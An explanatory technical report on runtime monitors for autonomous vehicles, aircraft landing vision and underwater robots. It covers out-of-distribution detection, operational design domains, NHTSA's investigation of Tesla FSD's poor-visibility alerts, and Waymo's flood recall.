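Rain added noise to the simulated radar, so emergency braking succeeded about 83% of the time in the lightest rain but less than 6% of the time in the heaviest. Suppose threats arise once a minute and the driving network fails to handle 40% of them. The estimated collision rate is then 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07 per minute in the lightest rain and 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.38 in the heaviest. For a rate λ, the chance of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt), so over one minute it rises from about 7% to 31%.

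Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's estimated collision rates with the actual collisions in 608 simulated scenes. ReSonAte's changing rate fit the results better than a constant rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7 (higher is better). The constant rate was the true average of 0.829 collisions per minute, calculated after the simulations. ReSonAte tended to overestimate the rate when it predicted more than one collision per minute.

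The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, mainly because of the neural network that detects unfamiliar images. At 15 m/s, a car would travel more than 3 m in each cycle instead of about 0.4 m.

In the preliminary underwater test, a simulated BlueROV2, a small vehicle with six thrusters, followed a pipeline and avoided obstacles. When one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60%, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the work among the thrusters. The engineers estimated the barriers' reliability from 350 simulations with varied obstacles and thruster faults, but without murky water or a current. They could add either condition, but they would first need simulations that show how it weakens each barrier.

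ReSonAte's assumption that barriers fail independently might also not hold in murky water. Two barriers that rely on the same sonar could fail together, and ReSonAte would then underestimate the risk.

ReSonAte is linked to a design-time guarantee through the safety case. If the estimated risk exceeds an agreed limit, the software can withdraw the claim that the risk is acceptable and order the vehicle to stop or surface. The engineering argument can therefore change with conditions, but it is still not a proof. The estimates are easiest to obtain for systems that crash often, like the simulated car. The team acknowledges that random simulations of a vehicle that rarely fails would contain few accidents to learn from.

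### Estimating the current and compensating for it

When the current is known, a vehicle can often correct for it instead of raising an alarm. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this each time a glider surfaces. The software simulates many possible outcomes of the next few dives, allowing for errors in the forecast of the current and in the glider's steering. It then chooses the heading with the lowest expected travel time, which may point well to one side of the goal.

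The team used the system in the North Sea for about three months and 1,000 km. In one deployment it shortened the glider's path by 9.55% compared with steering straight for the goal. This is strong evidence that planning can allow for currents in real water, but it concerns efficiency, and the system offers no safety guarantee. When bad weather blocks the satellite link, the glider follows its last instructions, which may no longer suit the current.

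A current is harder to handle when the sensor that helps detect it is failing. In *Software Adaptation for an Unmanned Undersea Vehicle*, Pfeffer, Wu and colleagues (2019) added a high current while degrading the Doppler velocity log of a REMUS 600, a torpedo-shaped vehicle. The log measures speed over the seabed from the echoes of sound pulses. Without it, an undetected current of 0.5 m/s puts the vehicle's position estimate off by 300 m after ten minutes.

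Pfeffer and colleagues' software reconstructs the missing speed signal from other sensors and adjusts the Kalman filter to allow for the extra noise and the current. They use probabilistic verification, which calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a requirement, to check that these adaptations don't make the vehicle behave dangerously. The Southampton, MBARI and glider monitors lack a formal safety check like this, though the check still relies on a model of the vehicle and the water.

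Sabouri (2026), in *Observer-Assisted Relative-Velocity Compensation with LPV-H∞ Robust Correction for 3D Trajectory Tracking*, tested how well a controller could compensate for currents in simulations of a REMUS vehicle. Software estimated the current from the difference between expected and actual motion, and the controller then calculated drag from the vehicle's speed through the water. This reduced the typical distance from the planned path from 4.04 m to 0.24 m in a constant current, and from 5.5 m to 1.1 m in a stronger, adverse current of roughly 0.5 m/s.

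Above about 0.6 m/s, the error grew to between 2 and 4.9 m because the thruster was too weak, even though the software could still estimate the current. Reducing the maximum thrust from 500 to 400 newtons had a similar effect, producing an error of 2.7 m in the constant current. At 300 newtons the error was 7.5 m, which was worse than with full thrust and no compensation.

Sabouri also proves that the tracking error stays within a bound, but only for a simplified model and while the thruster is below its limit. In the run with the 0.24 m error, the thruster was at its limit 17% of the time, so the proof did not cover that run. The good result has been shown only in simulation, and Sabouri calls for tests in water.

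The proof also requires the vehicle to turn. On a straight course, the software can still estimate the current along the vehicle's length, but it is not guaranteed to recover the sideways part. This is a serious gap for pipeline inspection, because the vehicle follows long straight sections and a sideways current could push it into the pipe. The software can calculate whether recent turns have been sufficient, and a runtime monitor could check this condition. Sabouri suggests that the vehicle could add turns to its route when needed, but leaves designing them to later work.

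## Three kinds of monitor for runway detection during landing

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports how often monitors missed a problem or raised a false alarm, which most of the underwater trials did not. The monitors checked a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land. The team, from French research laboratories and the aerospace company Thales, tested three kinds of monitor on the same images. One rejects images from outside the declared operating conditions, another rejects images unlike the training data, and the third rejects images on which this particular network is likely to be wrong.

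A vision-based landing system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so it must first draw a box around the runway. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two cover. If the boxes are the same size, one that is off sideways by 10% of its width passes (0.9/1.1 = 82%), but one that is off by 20% fails (0.8/1.2 = 67%).

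The images come from LARD, a collection of runway views generated mostly with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of its 12,212 training images met the position limits the team had declared, and the team discarded the rest. They trained a small version of YOLOv5, a standard object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and some of the images were outside the declared limits.

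### What each monitor rejects

The ODD for this task requires clear daylight, no rain or fog, and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. It also confines the aircraft to a cone that starts about 5.6 km from the runway and extends no more than 4° to either side, and it limits the aircraft's descent path and attitude. The **ODD monitor** checks the aircraft's position and attitude against these limits. It follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it. But it does not check the weather or the light, because the LARD dataset does not record them.

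The **OOD monitor** measures four properties of the image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

The **model-scope monitor** checks the values in the network's last layer before the output. The team recorded these values for every correct detection in the training images, grouped similar sets of values, and enclosed each group in a multidimensional box. The monitor rejects a new detection if its values fall outside all the boxes.

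If an aircraft approaches from 6° to one side in clear daylight, the ODD monitor rejects the image because the aircraft is outside the cone, even though the image may look normal and the network may find the runway. If the aircraft is inside the cone but its camera produces grainy images, the OOD monitor is most likely to react. If the image is clear but the network draws its box around a taxiway, only the model-scope monitor might detect the error, because the aircraft's position and the image's general appearance are both normal.

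### Results on ordinary images

Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. Dario and colleagues report three figures for each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set. The safety gain is the share of images on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the result. The residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong but the monitor accepted the result, and the availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor rejected the result. The last column below, calculated from these figures, gives the error rate among the images that the monitor accepted.

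| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
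| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because each combination catches nearly as many errors as the sum of what its members catch separately. All three together catch about half of the network's errors.

However, they do this by rejecting 41% of all images, and rejecting images at random at that rate would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network's error rate on the remaining images is 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% on all images. Only the model-scope monitor clearly picked out errors. The network was wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor.

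This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions of the safety argument. Outside the cone, that argument does not justify trusting the network, even when its output is correct. The figures also treat each image separately, while a real landing system receives a continuous stream and might tolerate a few rejected frames. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

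### Results with fog, blur and noise

A second experiment used test images altered with five kinds of corruption, each at three levels of severity. The corruption did not change the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor could not detect it, even though the written ODD excludes fog. The table shows six of the 15 conditions, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Errors with no monitor | Errors caught, OOD | Correct results rejected, OOD | Errors caught, model scope | Correct results rejected, model scope |
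|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy brightening | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In six of the 15 conditions, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image. This was justified under heavy noise, where the network was wrong on four images in five, but under light noise the network was still right on about two-thirds of them. Dario and colleagues accept these needless rejections because such corruption is rare in practice. The monitor also missed most of the errors caused by light and medium frosted-glass blur, apparently because the blur left its four measurements within their usual ranges.

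The model-scope monitor never caught much more than a third of the errors. Under heavy noise its alarms were worse than random. It rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones. This may be because it examines detections, so it has nothing to examine if the network finds no runway. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, and leaving the finer decisions to the model-scope monitor.

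### Measuring distance in feature space

Four simple measurements cannot reveal much about what an image shows. Many OOD detectors instead use the network's features, the list of numbers that one of its inner layers computes from an image. Similar images should produce similar features, so an image whose features are far from those of all the training images is probably unfamiliar. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turn this idea into a score:

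1. Run every training image through the network and record its features φ(x) from the layer before the output.
2. Divide each list of features by its length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, so that only its direction matters.
3. Do the same for the new image to obtain z*, and calculate its distance ‖z* − zᵢ‖ from every training image.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score. Using k = 50, for example, prevents one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar.
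5. Reject the image if its score exceeds a threshold, which developers typically set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

After step 2, the distance between two images is 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their features. An image whose k-th nearest training image is 10° away scores 0.17, and one whose k-th nearest is 40° away scores 0.68. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the first image and reject the second.

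An older method, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image is from the average of each class, relative to how widely that class spreads. It assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, but Sun and colleagues found that they didn't. With a network trained on small photographs in ten categories, and thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis method wrongly accepted 38% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 29% for the nearest-neighbour method. The nearest-neighbour figure varied from 18% to 48% depending on the source of the unfamiliar images, so a detection rate measured on one kind of unfamiliar image may not hold for another.

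Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the older method's performance varied greatly between networks, and that the normalisation in step 2 improved it consistently across 44 of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that distance in feature space is not the same as being out of distribution, and that larger networks and data sets do not remove the difference. For instance, a network that has learned only to find runways might compute much the same features for a straight road.

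Dario and colleagues would classify the nearest-neighbour method as a model-scope monitor, because it uses the network's internal values. When such a monitor raises an alarm, engineers cannot tell whether the image was strange or the network misread a normal one. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input.

### Novelty as a rough proxy for error

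Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by whether they catch errors, whatever they measure. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor would reject every input outside D_f. A perfect OOD detector would instead reject every input unlike the training data, so it would reject unfamiliar inputs that the network handles correctly and accept familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

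It is also unclear how much an image must change before it counts as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. A monitor that rejected every image from the first step would discard four correct answers for each error it prevented.

To measure the gap, they simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true labels, and tested it in 54 scenarios. Scenarios with new kinds of object should have suited it best, since a network cannot correctly classify an object outside its categories. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones. The best monitors for detecting novelty were also not always the best for detecting errors.

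These tests included many unfamiliar images, which makes the detector look more effective than it would if such images were rare. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images and always wrong on novel ones. A perfect OOD detector would catch about 94% of all errors if half the images were novel, but only about 14% if one in 100 were, because most errors would then occur on familiar images.

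An independent test on radar images supports the argument but also shows that novelty carries some information. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated images with heavy noise added, then applied the nearest-neighbour score to other images. For one network, the score marked 92% of the noise-free simulated images as outliers, but the network classified 92% of those outliers correctly. On real radar images taken from similar angles, all four networks they examined closely were 10 to 25 percentage points less accurate on outliers. A high score therefore justified more caution with the real images but not with the simulated ones.

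Part of the difficulty is that a general OOD detector does not distinguish changes that matter to the task from those that don't. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but does not change where the walls are.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, try to build a monitor that responds only to features relevant to locating the runway. Their network finds the runway's four corners. They broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns and sorted these into two groups. Patterns in the first group, such as runway edges, appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, while those in the second were tied to the look of one source. A simple classifier then checks each image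 for 34 of the patterns, most of them from the first group, and rejects the image if it finds too few.

The classifier achieved an AUC of 0.96, but the images it had to reject were crops with all four corners out of view. This shows that it can detect whether a runway is present. It is harder to detect when the network has slightly misplaced the corners of a visible runway, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

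### Who monitors the detector?

A detector built from data may fail in the same new conditions as the network it protects, because it also learned from a limited set of data. A second detector built from data to monitor the first could fail for the same reason.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) avoid neural detectors for this reason, since each "would itself require another ODD". In the runway experiment, for example, the model-scope monitor caught 20% of the network's errors on ordinary images but only 6% under heavy noise, when monitoring was most needed.

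*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by testing it on familiar data, which is plentiful, but cannot measure its missed-alarm rate in the same way, because no data set represents everything the system might encounter outside its intended conditions. Dario and colleagues' figures for fog and noise therefore may not hold for other corruptions, such as smoke or a cracked lens.

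The regress can stop at a check that engineers understand well enough to verify directly. The same work considers a component designed for use only in Germany. If half of all uses outside its intended conditions happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check catches at least 49.5% of all uses outside the intended conditions. This figure doesn't depend on a learned detector, but someone still has to justify the estimate that half of those uses happen abroad.

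### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Simple rules are hard to write when the limits depend on one another, as when an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on the weather. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center therefore use an explicit formula to calculate the boundary of the ODD from recorded data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) had already described aviation ODDs in terms of data. Christensen and colleagues object that the earlier approach may produce a different boundary if the same data arrive in a different order, and that it includes no formal way to compare two ODDs.

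In their method, each recorded operating state xᵢ, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes the centre of a smooth bump αᵢ. The bump has a height of 1 at that state and falls towards zero further away. The bumps combine into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a new state, and the others are negligible, the state's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-out data to set this threshold so that the method excludes no more than a chosen share of valid states. If they know that certain states are unacceptable, the software narrows the nearby bumps until those states score below a fixed limit. The same records always produce the same boundary, and engineers can trace any decision to the records behind it.

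Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose operating limits they knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part, then scored a million new states for each. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the limits. If it had accepted every state, the figure would have been 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

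The boundary was also very cautious. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of states like those on record, the method rejected 41% of the valid new states for the vertical part and 54% for the horizontal part. The records did not cover large areas of the permitted range, so they provided no evidence that those areas were valid. In a landing system, these rejections would add to the loss of availability that Dario and colleagues already consider too great.

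The method handles gaps in the data much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. When the team removed one region from the vertical data, the hull accepted 55% of new points there. The method accepted 4%, and 0.6% after the team marked the region as off-limits.

This reply avoids the learned detector but still depends on data. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary shows where records are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that pilots have often flown in will be inside the ODD if nobody has labelled it dangerous. The 10% limit on wrongly excluded states also assumes no distribution shift, and the team has not tested the method under one.

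A boundary of this kind also covers only the quantities engineers include in it. One derived from the aircraft positions in the runway study would have missed all 15 corruptions, as the ODD monitor did, because the fog and noise changed the images but not the positions. Adding visibility would help with fog if the aircraft could measure it reliably.

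## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The runway monitors ran on stored images, so no aircraft depended on them. Tesla has put a visibility monitor on public roads, in a driver-assistance system sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver supervises. A function called degradation detection is supposed to alert the driver if glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether it does so in time. The agency has reviewed nine crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

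### Why an attentive driver still needs the alert

Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. A poor degradation detector matters because drivers don't see the camera images and so can't always tell when FSD needs help. With the sun visor down, a driver may see a stopped car that the cameras can't pick up in the glare, and assume that FSD has detected it too.

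Suppose the Tesla is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and FSD normally brakes for a stopped car at a comfortable 3 m/s². It would start braking 25²/(2 × 3) = 104 m away. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² must start reacting 95 m away to stop in time. That leaves the driver about 10 m, or 0.4 seconds, to notice that FSD has not begun to brake. Drivers can brake before FSD does, but they would then have to override it at almost every stopped car.

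The safety argument in poor visibility therefore depends on the monitor warning the driver early enough to take over when the cameras cannot see well enough.

The driver is also a weaker fallback in these conditions, because fog and dust block human eyes as well as cameras. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that drivers may also become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well. Tesla checks their attention mainly with a cabin camera, but according to its owner's manual, this monitoring does not work if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Sun glare could therefore both impair the forward cameras and lead drivers to put on sunglasses that disable the attention check.

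### How early the alert must come

In a car travelling at speed v and braking at deceleration b, a driver who takes t seconds to react adds v·t to the braking distance v²/(2b). At 25 m/s, a 2-second reaction takes 50 m, and braking at 7 m/s² takes another 45 m. The table shows what happens when a car approaching a stationary vehicle keeps its speed until the driver brakes.

| Alert before reaching the vehicle | Distance at the alert | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
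|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 50 m | 0 m | 25 m/s |
| 3 s | 75 m | 25 m | 17 m/s |
| 3.5 s | 87.5 m | 37.5 m | 10 m/s |
| 3.8 s | 95 m | 45 m | No impact |

The 2-second reaction time is only illustrative, and a distracted driver who took 4 seconds would need 145 m. If the vehicle ahead were moving at 15 m/s in the same direction, a driver who reacted in 2 seconds would need a gap of only 27 m.

Each second of delay in the detector adds 25 m to these distances. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks for Tesla's research on drivers' reaction times.

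In fog that limits visibility to 50 m, an alert issued only when an obstacle appeared would come too late for a car travelling at 25 m/s. To stop in time with a 2-second reaction, the car could travel no faster than about 16 m/s, or 13 m/s if the detector took another second. The detector therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears.

### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. In the fatal crash, a Model Y struck a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Tom's Guide's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash*.

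On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which is often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Information on seven of the crashes came from reports that manufacturers must file or from the press, and information on the other two came from Tesla.

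NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect. In 2024, it described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026, it described a failure to detect that the system was impaired and to warn the driver, so the question had become whether a runtime monitor was failing to raise alarms when it should.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the alert again came too late or not at all. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so perception and the monitor failed together.

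These findings concern individual crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns" about the detector and that drivers "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. It has not shown that an earlier alert would have prevented each crash.

The nine crashes also do not give a rate of missed alarms, because NHTSA had no crash to review when the detector warned a driver in time and the driver slowed down. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help it calculate crash rates, but not for mileage by weather.

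The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA (2025) is separately auditing Tesla's late crash reports, which Tesla blamed on a data collection fault that it says it has fixed.

NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In December 2025 it asked for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 it asked for data on eight, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The titles of those letters do not show how many incidents involved poor visibility.

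### What Tesla changed

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The effect might have been only an earlier alert, with the crash still happening. Nine crashes are too few to show how much the update would help elsewhere. If they were a random sample, the true share of crashes it might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

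NHTSA has concerns about both the original detector and the updated one. When the agency opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

Tesla has also tried to improve what its cameras capture. According to NHTSA, Tesla described "direct photon-counting" on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has since asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the vehicles that can use it.

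Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so they remain a problem even if photon counting works well against glare. In fog that removes 3% of the contrast with each metre, a vehicle keeps 22% of its contrast with the background at 50 m and only 5% at 100 m. Better processing may extract more from a faint image, but it cannot restore detail that the fog has removed.

In 2024 Tesla also made the "FSD Degraded" alert less conspicuous by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. A driver looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message, and any delay in noticing it adds to the driver's reaction time. Tesla's reasons are not public, but it may have made the change because frequent loud warnings annoy drivers and teach them to ignore the alert. NHTSA asks for any studies behind the decision. It also asks how Tesla reduced false detections and unnecessary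 braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused the system to miss more real hazards.

### Unanswered questions in December 2026

The July letter contains 24 requests. NHTSA asks for the detector's counts of correct, false and missed alarms, its alarm thresholds, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data Tesla used to train and test it. With these figures, the agency could assess the detector much as Dario and colleagues assessed their runway monitors.

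NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD should drive through, which should make it hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. These are, in effect, the weather limits of its operational design domain. Tesla's public statements suggest very few limits. The agency lists 15 of these statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system can do. A driver who believes such a claim has less reason to take over when fog appears.

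Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the individual crashes, alert design and photon counting. By December 2026 none of Tesla's answers appeared to be public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case. The agency's public file shows no later software change for bad weather.

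Some of Tesla's answers to NHTSA may never become public. The agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire earlier response, so NHTSA could not release a public version. Without Tesla's figures, outside engineers cannot tell whether the updated detector warns drivers sooner.

### Would radar help?

Tesla developed the degradation detector when it began to abandon radar in mid-2021. Radar penetrates fog and dust much better than light does and is not impaired by sun glare. It can measure the distance and relative speed of a vehicle that a camera can barely detect. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light, so it copes better with glare than cameras do, though fog and dust scatter its pulses too. According to finanzen.at's *Tesla-Aktie trotzdem stark* (2026), experts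 and competitors criticise Tesla's reliance on cameras as not safe enough, while chief executive Elon Musk insists that cameras are sufficient.

Musk argues that a second sensor can make the car less safe. In messages published by Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Radar can produce false reflections, for example from an overhead sign, and the software must then determine which sensor to use.

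Suppose the cameras and the radar each miss 10% of hazards in glare, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a hazard, it misses only 1% of hazards, but it also brakes for every false detection by either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, it makes fewer false stops but misses 19% of hazards. Software can do better than either rule by judging which sensor is more reliable in the current conditions, but it has to recognise those conditions correctly.

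Both sides could be right about different kinds of driving. If radar raised crash risk by 1% in clear conditions and halved it in poor visibility, it would reduce overall risk only if poor visibility accounted for more than about 2% of the risk without radar. Musk's claim is about average safety across all driving, so it cannot settle what happens when the cameras are impaired, which is what NHTSA is investigating.

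Musk also conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and writes in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that Musk did not answer that point. The concession narrows the dispute to the quality of the radar and of the software that combines it with the cameras.

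An internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" might provide better evidence. NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would detect hazards that cameras miss. But the contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one technical scenario.

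If radar tracked a vehicle ahead that the cameras missed, the software could also alert the driver and leave the braking to them. A false reflection would then cause an unnecessary alert instead of a sudden stop. This check would address the cases in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. At 25 m/s, however, the radar would have to recognise a stationary vehicle from at least 95 m away to give a driver who reacts in 2 seconds enough room to stop.

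## Waymo's robotaxis on flooded roads

Tesla's system can prompt a person to take over in bad weather, even if the prompt comes too late. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have no driver, so they must recognise dangerous conditions and respond on their own. In April 2026 a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater ahead, slowed and drove into it, and the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and tightened the limits on when and where they may drive, but its cars have since got stuck in floods in two more cities.

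### Two floods in San Antonio

Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026 (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). On 4 April, crews had to pull an unoccupied car from high water at the corner of McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive (WPXI, 2026).

On 20 April another unoccupied car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (about 18 m/s) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

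Waymo restricted its operations the same day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April. The recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving software on every vehicle that can operate without a driver. NHTSA describes the defect in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May. On higher-speed roads, the software could let the car "slow and then drive into standing water", which could cause a loss of control.

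### From recognising a limit to reaching safety

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out what an automated vehicle must do when it leaves its ODD. Their example is a safety argument for driverless trucks that travel between logistics hubs. The trucks may use motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy snow. Loba and colleagues regard some ODD exits as inevitable on public roads, so the argument has to show that an exit does not create unreasonable risk. It makes three claims:

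1. The truck reads the conditions correctly, including the type of road and the amount of snow.
2. It compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises when they have crossed a limit.
3. It then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which takes it to a stable state where the remaining risk is acceptably low, such as a stop away from traffic.

The argument is based on a general template that contained only the first two claims. Loba and colleagues added the third for the trucks, and they say a template without it is deficient and needs correcting.

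The San Antonio car shows why the third claim needs its own evidence. It detected the water and slowed down but did not stop or turn away, so the failure lay more in its response than in its detection. The recall report gives no cause, so it is unclear whether the software failed to treat the water as a limit, or treated it as one and chose the wrong manoeuvre.

Detection may still have been incomplete. A camera or laser sensor can show that there is water on the road without showing how deep it is or how fast it is flowing, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in the rain. The software therefore has to act on a probability. If p is the chance that the water is impassable, stopping is the better choice when

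p · (harm from entering impassable water) > (1 − p) · (harm from stopping needlessly)

If entering deep water is 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep is above 1/21, or about 5%. Slowing down gives the car more time to assess the water and shortens its stopping distance, but this helps very little if the car then enters the water anyway.

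Loba and colleagues suggest measuring the steps separately while the trucks are in service, for example by tracking how often a truck fails to detect heavy snow and how often its minimal risk manoeuvres succeed. If a truck detects heavy snow 95% of the time, recognises the exit in 99% of those cases and completes the manoeuvre in 98% of the cases it recognises, it handles about 92% of exits as intended. If it completed only one manoeuvre in ten, it would handle fewer than 10% as intended, but its detection rate would still be 95%. These figures are illustrative, since the case study is a worked example with no data from real trucks.

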